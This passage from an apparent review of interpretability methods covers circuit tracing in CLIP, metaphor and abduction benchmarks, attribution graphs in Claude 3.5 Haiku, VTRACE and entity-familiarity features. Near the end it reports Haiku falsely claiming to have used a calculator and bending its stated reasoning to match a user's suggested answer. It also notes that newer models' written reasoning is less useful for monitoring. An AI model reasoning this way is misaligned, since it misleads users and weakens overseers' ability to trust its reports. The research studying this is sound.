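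To trace the circuits, Ding and colleagues trained a transcoder for every layer, the kind of simplified stand-in that Damianos and colleagues used on Gemma 3. Each transcoder has 49,152 features, of which at most 1,024 are active at a time. Substituting transcoders for the original components in all 12 layers of CLIP lowered its accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%, so they approximate the model well. The researchers then adapted a method for tracing circuits in language models, which estimates how much an earlier feature s contributes to a later feature t:

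contribution = activity of s × ∂(activity of t) / ∂(activity of s)

The method starts from the label's score and works backwards, dividing the credit at each step in proportion to the contributions. For example, if "angry" receives 3 from a "fire" feature and 1 from a "frown" feature, they get 0.75 and 0.25 of the credit. If "fire" in turn receives 2 from "red" and 1 from "pointed shape", its 0.75 is divided into 0.50 for "red" and 0.25 for "pointed shape". One path through this circuit is red → fire → angry. The method ignores negative contributions, so a feature that counted against "angry" would not appear.

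A feature's name may not describe what the feature responds to. A feature is called "fire" if it tends to be more active for icons that contain fire and the icon being explained also contains fire. It could still be responding to a colour or shape that usually comes with fire. The researchers also averaged each feature's activity over the whole image before tracing, so a circuit shows the inferential step but not where the fire is, while a heat map shows only the location.

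### What the paths contain

Ding and colleagues traced 1,000 icons in each of three groups: icons without the written label, icons consisting mostly of the label, and icons combining the label with pictures. The average circuit had 162 features, and a typical path ran through about four of them.

Colours and simple shapes received most of the credit in every layer of CLIP, although the share for objects, abstract ideas and text grew gradually in later layers. A path from colours through objects to the abstract label is therefore a general tendency rather than a fixed sequence. In some groups of paths, perceptual features dominated all the way to the label, and in others objects did. The features' names grew steadily closer in meaning to the label on some paths, but on others the similarity peaked early or dipped in the middle.

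Written text had its own route. For an icon with the word "bang", one path began with features for black strokes, passed through a feature for "font", and ended at the label. Tracing such a route could help explain the label given to an icon that shows the word "NEWS" beside a microphone and a globe. A heat map might highlight all three, but the circuit could show whether most of the attribution passed through the writing. The text route was much weaker in DINOv2, as we would expect from a model that never learned to match images with words.

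### How well the evidence supports the circuits

To test whether the circuits affect the label, the researchers added random noise to the features on the paths with the most credit. When they disrupted half of the traced credit at a noise scale of 3, the probability of the correct label fell about sevenfold. Adding noise to the same number of randomly chosen features outside the circuit had almost no effect. However, about 95% of features are inactive for any given image, so most of those chosen were probably inactive, which weakens the comparison.

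A second experiment removed everything except the circuit. The label's score collapsed, but it returned to 98% of its original value when the researchers restored the most active 4% of the outside features. When they replaced the circuit with random features, restoring the outside features did not help. The circuit therefore seems to be necessary for the label but not enough to produce it on its own.

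Neither experiment tests the link between fire and anger. The noise affected whole paths, and most of the credit on them belonged to colours and shapes. Disrupting colours and shapes would probably make it hard for CLIP to recognise anything, including a campfire.

The researchers also had people judge 300 links between a feature's name and the label. Of the links on which most annotators agreed, 74.6% had an identifiable relation, compared with 22.9% of controls that paired the name with the wrong label. The 74.6% includes 21.3% in which the name meant the label or a type of it, which involves no figurative step, and 45.6% that were metonymy. The comparison may make the circuits look better than they are, because the names come from lists of things visible in icons for that label. Almost any word from an "angry" icon is likely to seem more related to "angry" than to a random label, regardless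 of how the model used it. A harder control would use words from the same icon whose features received little credit.

The last check tested whether the circuits merely repeat word associations from the captions CLIP learned from. The correlation between a concrete word's credit in a circuit and how strongly it co-occurred with the label in captions was only 0.06 to 0.08. Ding and colleagues conclude that caption co-occurrence can't explain the circuits. That is reasonable for words that appear together in captions, but CLIP learns from captions paired with images, so a picture of a flame captioned "so angry" could teach it to associate fire with anger without the word "fire" appearing.

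Ding and colleagues acknowledge that icons are much simpler than photographs and follow conventions that can differ between cultures. They also note that transcoders are approximations that may miss information or spread it over several features, and that the circuits may not be the only mechanism that produces the label. A further difficulty is that CLIP chooses labels and does not write text. In a vision-language model, the encoder might only detect the flame, and the language model, whose training text contains a great deal about both flames and anger, might then infer the anger.

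### What the explanation of a metaphor needs

For *MetaCLUE*, Akula, Driscoll and colleagues (2022) had people describe metaphorical advertisements in the form "A is as [property] as B". One description was "Ketchup is as hot as a volcano". An explanation of that reading needs three parts:

- the thing meant, which is the ketchup
- the thing that represents it, which is the volcano
- the property carried from one to the other, which is heat

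"Hot" presumably changes meaning between the volcano and the ketchup, since a volcano is hot to the touch and the ketchup is spicy. A heat map could mark the bottle and the volcano, but no region of the image corresponds to spiciness.

Sometimes even the first two parts are hard to mark. Akula and colleagues drew more than 30,000 boxes on 5,061 advertisements and recorded whether each box showed the concept explicitly, suggested it through context, or conveyed it through text or a logo. The message of one advertisement is that a parking assistant is as safe as parking far from other objects. Parking far from other objects is a situation that the viewer has to work out from the scene.

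The order of the two concepts also matters, because the advertisement is for ketchup, not volcanoes. When Akula and colleagues gave three versions of CLIP the correct sentence and one with the concepts swapped, CLIP scored the correct sentence higher only 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on the advertisements raised this to 44% to 46%. The result fits Garg and Shani's finding that CLIP represents "cat on mat" and "mat on cat" almost identically. An explanation of CLIP's score that stated which concept stood for the other would therefore probably include a distinction that CLIP had not made.

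Metonymy creates a different problem, since several clues often point to the same idea. In *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy*, Ghosh, Liu and Jiang (2026) give the example of a judge, which a picture can suggest by showing a courtroom, a gown, a gavel or law books. If any one of these is enough, the clues duplicate each other, like the two kettles in the earlier photograph. Ghosh and colleagues generated 2,000 such images and asked people and models which of four concepts each one suggested. People were right 86.9% of the time, and the best model, from 2025, was right 65.9% of the time. A multiple-choice score doesn't show which clues a model used, or whether it needed more than one.

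### Metaphors with written explanations

Researchers have also built datasets that spell out the step from what an image shows to what it means. *MemeCap* (Hwang and Shwartz, 2023) contains 6,300 memes and records the literal description of each one separately from its visual metaphors. *Understanding Figurative Meaning through Explainable Visual Entailment* (2024) requires a model to decide whether an image supports or contradicts a caption and to explain the decision in writing.

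*M³R-Bench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 images with accompanying text, mostly advertisements. For each one, a model has to decide whether there is a metaphor, name the thing meant and the thing that represents it, and classify the overall sentiment. The model also has to explain the evidence, the comparison and the sentiment in separate stages. The property that the metaphor carries from one thing to the other has no field of its own, so it appears only in the written explanation.

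GPT-5.5 got all four fields right for 18.4% of the examples, or 23.0% with a more detailed prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model that Jiang and colleagues trained for the task reached 37.9%. These figures are low partly because the researchers kept only examples on which five models, including GPT-5.5, had not agreed sufficiently.

The combined score is also a poor measure of how well a model understands metaphors. Of all the examples, 49% contain no metaphor and 49.5% have a positive sentiment. If sentiment is distributed similarly with and without a metaphor, a program that always answered "no metaphor, positive" would score about 24%, which is higher than GPT-5.5's score.

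Jiang and colleagues examined 100 mistakes by GPT-4o, an older model. In 43, the model relied on slogans or promotional language and ignored the picture. In another 26, it named a broad theme instead of the things being compared. In the paper's example, a model might answer "low-carbon development" for an image that presents a solar farm as a flowing river. In 21, GPT-4o failed to interpret the visual evidence. A heat map over the image would be misleading for the first kind of error, because the reading came from the slogan.

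The researchers scored each written explanation by how closely it matched a human-checked reference, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Their training experiments suggest that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Before a final round of reinforcement learning, a version trained to write explanations as well as labels got all four fields right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a version trained on labels alone. Writing explanations helped more with some individual fields, but the model could evidently learn to produce most of its fully correct answers without writing explanations.

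### Keeping the clue and the inference apart

The *Sherlock* dataset separates what is visible in an image from what someone concludes from it. In *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes*, Hessel, Hwang and colleagues (2022) showed people photographs and film stills and asked them to mark a region, describe what was there (the clue), and write something that the clue suggested but did not show (the inference). One person marked "people wearing nametags" and inferred that "the people don't know each other". The dataset has 363,000 such pairs for 103,000 images.

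People also rated 31% of the inferences as definitely true, 51% as likely and 18% as only possible. This kind of reasoning, from evidence to its most plausible explanation, is called abduction, and it can lead to a false conclusion even when the clue is accurate. Wet pavement suggests recent rain, but someone may have washed the street.

The same format would suit the icon, with the flame as the region, "a flame above a face" as the clue, and "the person is angry" as the inference. A reader could check the clue against the picture and then decide separately whether the inference follows. With only a heat map and the word "angry", a reader who doubts the label can't tell whether the clue or the inference is wrong.

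However, a single region rarely contains all the evidence. Hessel and colleagues trained CLIP to pick, from about 1,000 candidates, the inference a person had written for a marked region of an image. It chose correctly 30.5% of the time with the full image, 24.8% when they hid everything outside the region, and 18.9% when they hid the region. In one photograph, the clue was "chipped paint and rusted umbrella poles", and the inference was that "this beach furniture does not get put inside at night". The clue supports that inference only if the surroundings show a beach. An explanation in this format may therefore need a second region or a short description of the setting.

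The researchers also tested whether a model could match each inference to the right region, given all the regions people had marked in an image. The best model was right 87% of the time and a person 92%. But a model that received only the position and size of each region still got 57%, compared with 30% for random matching. Good performance on this task is therefore only partly due to understanding the clues. As in the pointing game, the marked regions record what people noticed, not what a model used.

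### Asking models for both

*VER-Bench* (Qiang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) requires the model itself to supply the clues. The model answers a question about a photograph and lists visual clues, each with the reasoning based on it. The clues cover only 0.25% of the image on average. For instance, a hull number can identify a ship when its size and colour can't. Annotators drew boxes around the clues, but the models only had to describe them in words.

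A language model graded each response in four ways. The table shows the results for four of the 15 models, out of 100.

| Model | Correct answer | Expected clues found | Reasoning matches reference | Clues and reasoning support the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 46.7 | 54.5 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.8 | 38.2 | 46.6 | 92.0 |
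| InternVL2-8B | 35.2 | 16.5 | 22.2 | 83.9 |

Every model scored higher on its answers than on the clues it found. Some of those answers may have been guesses, or the models may have used valid clues that the annotators did not list. Gemini's lead is also hard to interpret, because Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions, answers and clues.

In the last column, InternVL2-8B's clues and reasoning supported its own answers almost as well as Gemini's did, even though it found few of the expected clues and was usually wrong. Even a weak model can write an explanation that fits its answer, so a reader who judges an explanation by how well it leads to the conclusion would learn little about whether the conclusion is right.

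Current models still make mistakes both in perceiving clues and in drawing inferences. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, wrote 522 questions about things that an image or video implies without showing, such as why someone stops running after a bus. They rejected any question that a close-up of the relevant area would make easy. People answered 93.1% correctly, and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6%. The researchers attributed 53% of the models' failures to misperceiving something visible and 41% to a wrong inference about something not shown. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue. This error should be fairly easy to spot in the clue-and-inference format, because the cue would be missing from the list.

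### Whether the written link played any part

A model might write "the flame suggests anger" because people often explain such icons that way, even if it chose the label because of the frown. The explanation would be plausible but would have played no role in the model's choice of label. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, 2026) allows for this possibility by analysing models' written reasoning only as output, without assuming that it describes their internal computation.

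Guo and colleagues found direct evidence that models can write such links without using an image. When they removed the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell to 6.6%. Its remaining correct answers were mostly to questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and invented details to support it. These details resemble the mirages described earlier.

Changing the icon would test whether the flame mattered. The table uses invented probabilities for the label "angry".

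| Change to the icon | If fire matters | If only the colour matters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Flame replaced by a grey cloud | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Flame replaced by a red balloon | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Flame recoloured blue | 0.74 | 0.37 |

Replacing the flame with a cloud has the same effect in both columns, so that edit alone would confirm that the flame was the clue but would not show what the model inferred from it. The balloon and blue flame edits distinguish the two possibilities. In the last column, the explanation "the flame suggests anger" identifies the right region but gives the wrong reason.

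Editing the picture does not settle whether the model used an internal representation of fire. To test this, researchers could suppress only the feature named "fire", leaving "red" and "frown" active, and compare the result with suppressing an equally active feature in the same layer. If the model uses fire to infer "angry", suppressing the "fire" feature should make "angry" less probable, and the drop should be larger than for an unrelated label such as "sleepy". They could then activate the "fire" feature when the model is shown an icon with a frown but no flame, which should make "angry" more probable. Finding no effect would be harder to interpret, because the information about fire might be spread over several features.

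Ding and colleagues did not run this test on individual links, and CLIP writes no explanations to compare with the result. The experiment would need a vision-language model that gives both a label and a reason. If suppressing "fire" left the label just as probable while the model still wrote that the flame suggests anger, that would be good evidence that the written link was unnecessary. A reason can influence the label only if the model writes it first, because it then becomes part of the input.

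Ding and colleagues report a few image edits for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, a model that writes its reasoning. In one example, they showed it a shopping page with three package sizes and asked it to choose the best deal. It calculated the price per gram and correctly chose the largest. When they added a "BEST PRICE" badge to the medium size, it skipped the calculation, cited the badge and chose the medium. This change in choice supports the written reason, but it is one constructed example, and the model might have chosen any option with a conspicuous label. Testing a badge of the same size and colour that read "NEW" would show whether the words mattered.

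## Answers reached through intermediate steps

Most people asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model may take the same step internally without writing "Texas", or it may write "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin". Attribution methods can score this step only when it is written, because they score tokens.

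A heat map over the question has one value for each word, so it has none for "Texas", which the question doesn't mention. The map would probably mark "Dallas" and "capital" however the model reached its answer. Suppose that in one model, "Dallas" contributes 0.5 to "Austin" through an internal representation of Texas and 0.1 directly. Another model has memorised "Austin" as the answer to questions about Dallas and capitals, so "Dallas" contributes the full 0.6 directly. "Dallas" gets a score of 0.6 in both. If the question instead named a small Texan town that rarely appears in text alongside Austin, only the first model would be likely to answer correctly.

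A correct answer does not show whether the model took the intermediate step, either. Models often fail two-step questions like this one unless they write out their reasoning, even when they can answer each part separately. Much of their success seems to come from memorised answers.

### Building an attribution graph

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the hidden step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They then traced the answer with an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which internal features contributed to an output and how those features affected one another. Ding and colleagues used this kind of tracing for their icons.

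*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build such a graph. Besides attention, a language model has processing layers, which work on each token separately. The researchers train a transcoder to imitate them. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with perhaps a hundred active at any one token.

The researchers then run the model on the text of interest and fix its attention weights at the values from that run. They add correction terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so that this replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. They calculate the direct effect of one feature on another with the same formula as in the icon circuits. With attention fixed, the effects that reach a feature add up to its total input.

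Even a short text can produce millions of connections between features, so the researchers prune the graph of these connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can remain. The researchers label the features by reading passages of text that activate them, then group features with related labels by hand.

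In the Dallas graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activated a group of features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both routes raised the score of "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku seems to combine the two-step route through "Texas" with a memorised shortcut.

### Swapping Texas for California

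An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. They first suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the group for naming a capital, and Haiku answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

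The researchers then replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They found features for California by tracing the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they ran the Dallas sentence again, suppressing its "Texas" features and activating the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", although the text still said "Dallas". They made similar swaps with other places, and those that were not US states sometimes needed stronger activation to change the answer.

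This is strong evidence for the hidden step, because a model that relied only on the memorised shortcut should not answer "Sacramento". However, the "California" features came from a sentence whose answer was "Sacramento", so they might represent that city as well as the state. A good control would be to ask for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the features represent California, the same swap should produce "Los Angeles".

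*ADAG* (2026) traced a similar question in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and grouped the features automatically. The paper then tested each group by steering (changing the group's activity while the model runs). The table shows some of the results.

| Group of features steered | Most likely answer | Next most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Western state capitals | Austin (96.5%) | Texas (1.4%) |
| State name bias | Austin (94.1%) | The (2.8%) |
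| Capital city first token | Texas (93.4%) | Oklahoma (3.2%) |
| Dallas Texas | Austin (52.7%) | Oklahoma (22.1%) |

The third row fits the two-step account well. When the group for capitals was altered, the model named the state, as if it had completed only the first step. The last row is less informative because one group covers both the city and the state. Many of the other groups had labels about unrelated states and barely affected the answer, so a reader who saw only the graph could easily overestimate their importance.

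### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the texts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

The graphs have a major gap because they hold attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku correctly answered "B". The graph traced that answer to features active just after the letter B in the question, but not to anything that identified 1945 as the right year. The model had apparently used attention to select the correct option, and the graph doesn't explain that selection. By contrast, the graph works well for the Dallas question because the crucial step takes place in the processing layers.

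The correction terms can also hide a step, since researchers cannot interpret them or trace what caused them. In the graph for one malicious request with scrambled spelling, almost everything at the scrambled words was a correction term. Inactive features do not appear in the graph, even if their inactivity explains the output. In the circuits behind invented facts, for example, the feature that would have made the model decline may be inactive and therefore missing from the graph.

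The replacement model may also reach the same output differently from the original model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues removed individual features from the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The predicted and measured effects of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72. When they changed the internal state of both models, the results were fairly similar one layer later but diverged further over subsequent layers. A long chain of features is therefore less reliable than a single connection, unless researchers have tested its effect on the final answer.

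Labels such as "Texas" are simplifications. The researchers wrote twelve texts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. A single step in a diagram may be several narrower features that a person grouped together.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several explanation methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible results even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives. The swap to "Sacramento" tests against one such alternative, a memorised shortcut, and a random network could not pass that test. The labels on the rest of the graph have much weaker support.

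### Reading hidden steps as text

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitoring its models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

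Cammarata is more optimistic about complete explanations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons in very large models without first training a transcoder or similar substitute.

Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a simpler tool called the J++ lens. Like the logit lens, it reads out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers, but it uses gradients averaged over many token positions. This version groups similar internal states and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In preliminary tests, it recovered the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did.

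For the Dallas question, a tool like this might return "Texas", which is much easier to read than a graph. But it would show only that the concept was present. A model that had memorised "Austin" might also represent Texas, just because the question mentions a city there. Researchers would still need something like the California swap to find out whether the answer depended on that concept. A translation in full sentences could also add plausible details that the internal activity did not contain.

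### Adding up paths through written steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, an image can affect the answer indirectly, by influencing the words that lead to it. VTRACE, the September 2026 method discussed earlier for its Shapley split between image and text, traces this indirect influence. Yuan and colleagues begin by scoring every pair of tokens. In each attention layer, they take the earlier token's contribution to the later one and subtract the average contribution of all input tokens of the same kind, so an image patch gets credit only for what distinguishes it from other patches. They then measure how far the result points in the same direction as the overall change that attention makes to the later token. Finally, they set negative scores to zero, average over the layers and divide by the largest score.

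In one of their examples, the image shows an officer in a cap, and the reasoning includes the words "wearing" and "badge". Suppose the patch with the cap has a score of 0.05 for its direct effect on the answer, 0.5 for its effect on "badge", and "badge" has 0.8 for its effect on the answer. The score of a path is the product of its steps, and the total is the sum over all paths:

0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45

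If a path through "wearing" adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the total rises to 0.63, while the best single path still scores 0.40. In the actual example, the cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct attribution, 51st by the best single path and 2nd by the total over all paths.

With many tokens, the same calculation uses a table of pairwise scores, W:

all paths = W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. W² gives the total over all two-step paths, W³ over all three-step paths, and so on. The series ends because a token can only affect later ones. The last expression gives the exact sum without listing the paths, so scoring the inputs for a whole response took only about 0.26 seconds.

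The final score of a token also includes paths that pass through it on their way to the answer:

score = (1 + total reaching the token) × total from the token to the answer

If the cap's patch receives 0.2 from earlier tokens, its score is 1.2 × 0.63 = 0.76. This scoring may favour patches near the end of the image, since more tokens come before them.

Summing every path could let many small scores that are mostly noise overwhelm the direct evidence in a long response. Suppose 100 written tokens lie between a patch and the answer, and every pairwise score is 0.1. The direct score is 0.1, but the sum over all paths is 0.1 × 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 1,378. If every score is 0.01, the sum is only 0.027. VTRACE can discount longer paths, but does not by default.

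The last stage of VTRACE puts image and text scores on a common scale. Suppose the scores of the image patches add up to 1 and those of the prompt's words add up to 9, but the Shapley split gives the image 25% of the credit. VTRACE multiplies every image score by 3, so the image has 3 of the new total of 12, or 25%. The patches stay in the same order but move up relative to the words. When a model correctly counted two dogs, seven of VTRACE's ten highest-scored tokens were image patches, while two earlier methods each had none in their top ten.

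### Results on six benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The table gives the insertion and deletion results when they altered only the image. The best competing method varies by cell.

| Benchmark | VTRACE, insertion | Best rival, insertion | VTRACE, deletion | Best rival, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
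| MMStar | 0.600 | 0.563 | 0.352 | 0.384 |
| MathVista | 0.662 | 0.600 | 0.311 | 0.354 |
| MMMU | 0.665 | 0.627 | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.645 | 0.604 | 0.378 | 0.413 |
| MathVerse | 0.684 | 0.644 | 0.296 | 0.341 |
| VisualPuzzles | 0.557 | 0.531 | 0.309 | 0.324 |

VTRACE did better in every comparison. When the researchers altered image and text tokens together, its average lead was 7.1% on insertion and 18.0% on deletion. Most of the benefit came from the indirect paths. Without them, insertion in the combined test fell from 0.610 to 0.470, so summing every path evidently helps despite the risk of accumulating noise.

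The researchers also used a measure that compares each token's share of the total score with its share of the effect on the response. VTRACE did best on this measure too, though it also ignores how much the response depended on the image overall.

The absolute values need some care because Yuan and colleagues adjust each curve before calculating its area, so that a deletion curve never rises and an insertion curve never falls. This lowers the deletion score and raises the insertion score for any method, so even a random order of patches would probably score higher on insertion than on deletion. The adjustment also hides cases in which removing a patch made the response more likely.

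### Support for the text as written

VTRACE has the same limitation because it keeps only positive contributions. If the officer stood in front of a fancy-dress shop, VTRACE could not show that the shop sign counted against the answer "police officer". It would also miss support from two negative effects, as when a patch counteracts a misleading word.

A positive pairwise score means that a token's contribution was in the same direction as the overall change at a later token. That change may not have made the answer more likely, so the scores don't measure changes in probability. They also cover only what attention moves between tokens. Attribution graphs, by contrast, trace the processing layers but treat attention as fixed.

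VTRACE explains the response that the model wrote, whether or not that response is true. The researchers froze each response before scoring it and included wrong answers. For images, VTRACE identified the patches behind wrong answers almost as well as those behind correct ones. Its insertion scores were 0.636 on wrong answers and 0.644 on correct ones, and its deletion scores were 0.398 and 0.333, respectively.

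Freezing the response also limits what the tests can show. Covering the cap may make "badge" less likely and so lower the probability of the whole response, but "badge" is still in the text when the model reaches the answer. The results are therefore good evidence that VTRACE finds the patches the whole response depended on, but weaker evidence that the cap affected the answer through the word "badge".

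A researcher could test that path by covering the cap and letting the model write new reasoning. If "badge" disappeared and the answer changed, the researcher could put "badge" back into the text with the cap still covered. If the original answer returned, the word had probably carried at least some of the cap's influence.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the cause

Tracing paths through a model's written reasoning shows which tokens affected one another, but that reasoning may still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare three cases in Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph indicated that it did compute the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no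 sign of a real calculation.

In the third case, the model again needed the cosine and then had to multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. According to the graph, it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested answer by 5 to get a cosine that would fit. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved its response away from 0.8.

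When the researchers also changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning in the cosine problem always ended at whatever number the user had suggested, while in the square-root problem the model always reached the correct answer. This test is especially useful because it needs no access to the model's internal state. The graphs also show how the model arrived at 0.8, but not why it used the suggestion. The examples were artificial, and the researchers already had a clear idea of what they might find.

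A method like VTRACE could help with the third case. It would presumably give a high score to the path from the user's "4" to the written "0.8", which would alert a reader that the supposed calculation depended on the suggested answer. It would still not show the division, because that step was hidden between two written ones.

Some evidence suggests that written reasoning is less complete for images than for text. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, who introduced biases into the images and text they gave to vision-language models. In their reasoning, the models were less likely to acknowledge subtle visual cues than explicit cues in the text. If this is generally true, written reasoning is most likely to leave out the kind of influence that an image heat map is supposed to reveal.

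Newer models may also write down less of what they compute. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI similarly found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

To test whether a written step such as "Dallas is in Texas" matters, a researcher could change it to "Dallas is in California" and let the model continue. An answer of "Sacramento" would show that the model can use the written step, much as the feature swap did for the hidden step. It would not prove that the model needed the original step, because "Texas" may also have been available internally. If the model still answered "Austin" when prevented from writing any reasoning, the written step was correct but unnecessary.

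## Invented facts and citations in text

A model that correctly answers "Austin" learned that fact in training, but it may have no fact to recall when asked about an obscure person. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "Pickleball". An attribution map over the text would probably mark "sport", which explains why the answer is a sport, but no word in the text explains why that sport is pickleball.

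Replacing the name would show how little it contributed to the answer. Suppose "pickleball" has a probability of 0.06 after "Michael Batkin" and an average of 0.05 after other unfamiliar names, a log ratio of only 0.18. If "basketball" has a probability of 0.72 after "Michael Jordan" and 0.06 after unfamiliar names, its log ratio is 2.5. An explanation of the invented answer should report the small ratio and explain why the model answered instead of declining.

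### Declining by default

Haiku named a sport for Batkin only when it was continuing plain text. When the researchers asked it the question in its role as a chat assistant, its reply was an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of such a person. Training on plain text makes a guess more likely, because sentences like the one Haiku was continuing usually end with a sport, and developers later train the assistant not to guess.

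Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace the apology through the model's internal features. It came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to chat-formatted prompts in general activated this group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activated the group further, and these also seem to be active for any name unless suppressed. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

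This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several of the familiar-name features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

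An explanation of the invented answer therefore has to cover both the refusal, which the familiar name suppressed, and the choice of a well-known deep learning paper, which Karpathy's association with that field presumably made likely. A graph traced back from the paper's title could show the association but not the inactive "can't answer" features, so researchers have to trace those separately to learn what suppressed them.

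### Turning refusals into inventions and back

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The changes that did work also had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

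Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but breaks down the model's internal state at one point instead of imitating a component. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for features that were active for only one of these groups at the last token of the name. One feature responded to the film title "12 Angry Men", and another to the invented title "20 Angry Men".

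Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made a 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent basketball player. The unknown-entity feature also made later attention heads attend less to the entity's name. Those heads normally copy facts about the entity to the end of the prompt, so the feature may affect what the model can recall as well as whether it answers.

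Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found larger effects in both directions with the newer Gemma-4-12B. The method takes the difference between the model's average internal states for well-known and unfamiliar athletes, then adds or subtracts a multiple of it while the model writes. Subtracting it raised refusals for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it lowered refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Random changes of the same size never produced a refusal and often made the text incoherent. The experiment used only 42 athletes in each group, and the difference was tested on the same athletes used to compute it.

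### Does the model ordinarily use these features?

Strong steering shows what a feature can do, which may differ from what it does at its ordinary level. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested this on Ferrando and colleagues' two features. Che and Li reproduced the effect of strong steering, which raised refusals on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown-entity feature to a value near the top of its natural range, at the last token of the name only. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Raising the feature beyond its natural range at the same token increased refusals by 12 points.

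They also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about known ones. This reproduced 12% of the natural difference in refusals, and copying in the other direction removed 7% of it. The figures for the known-entity feature were 5% and 20%. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

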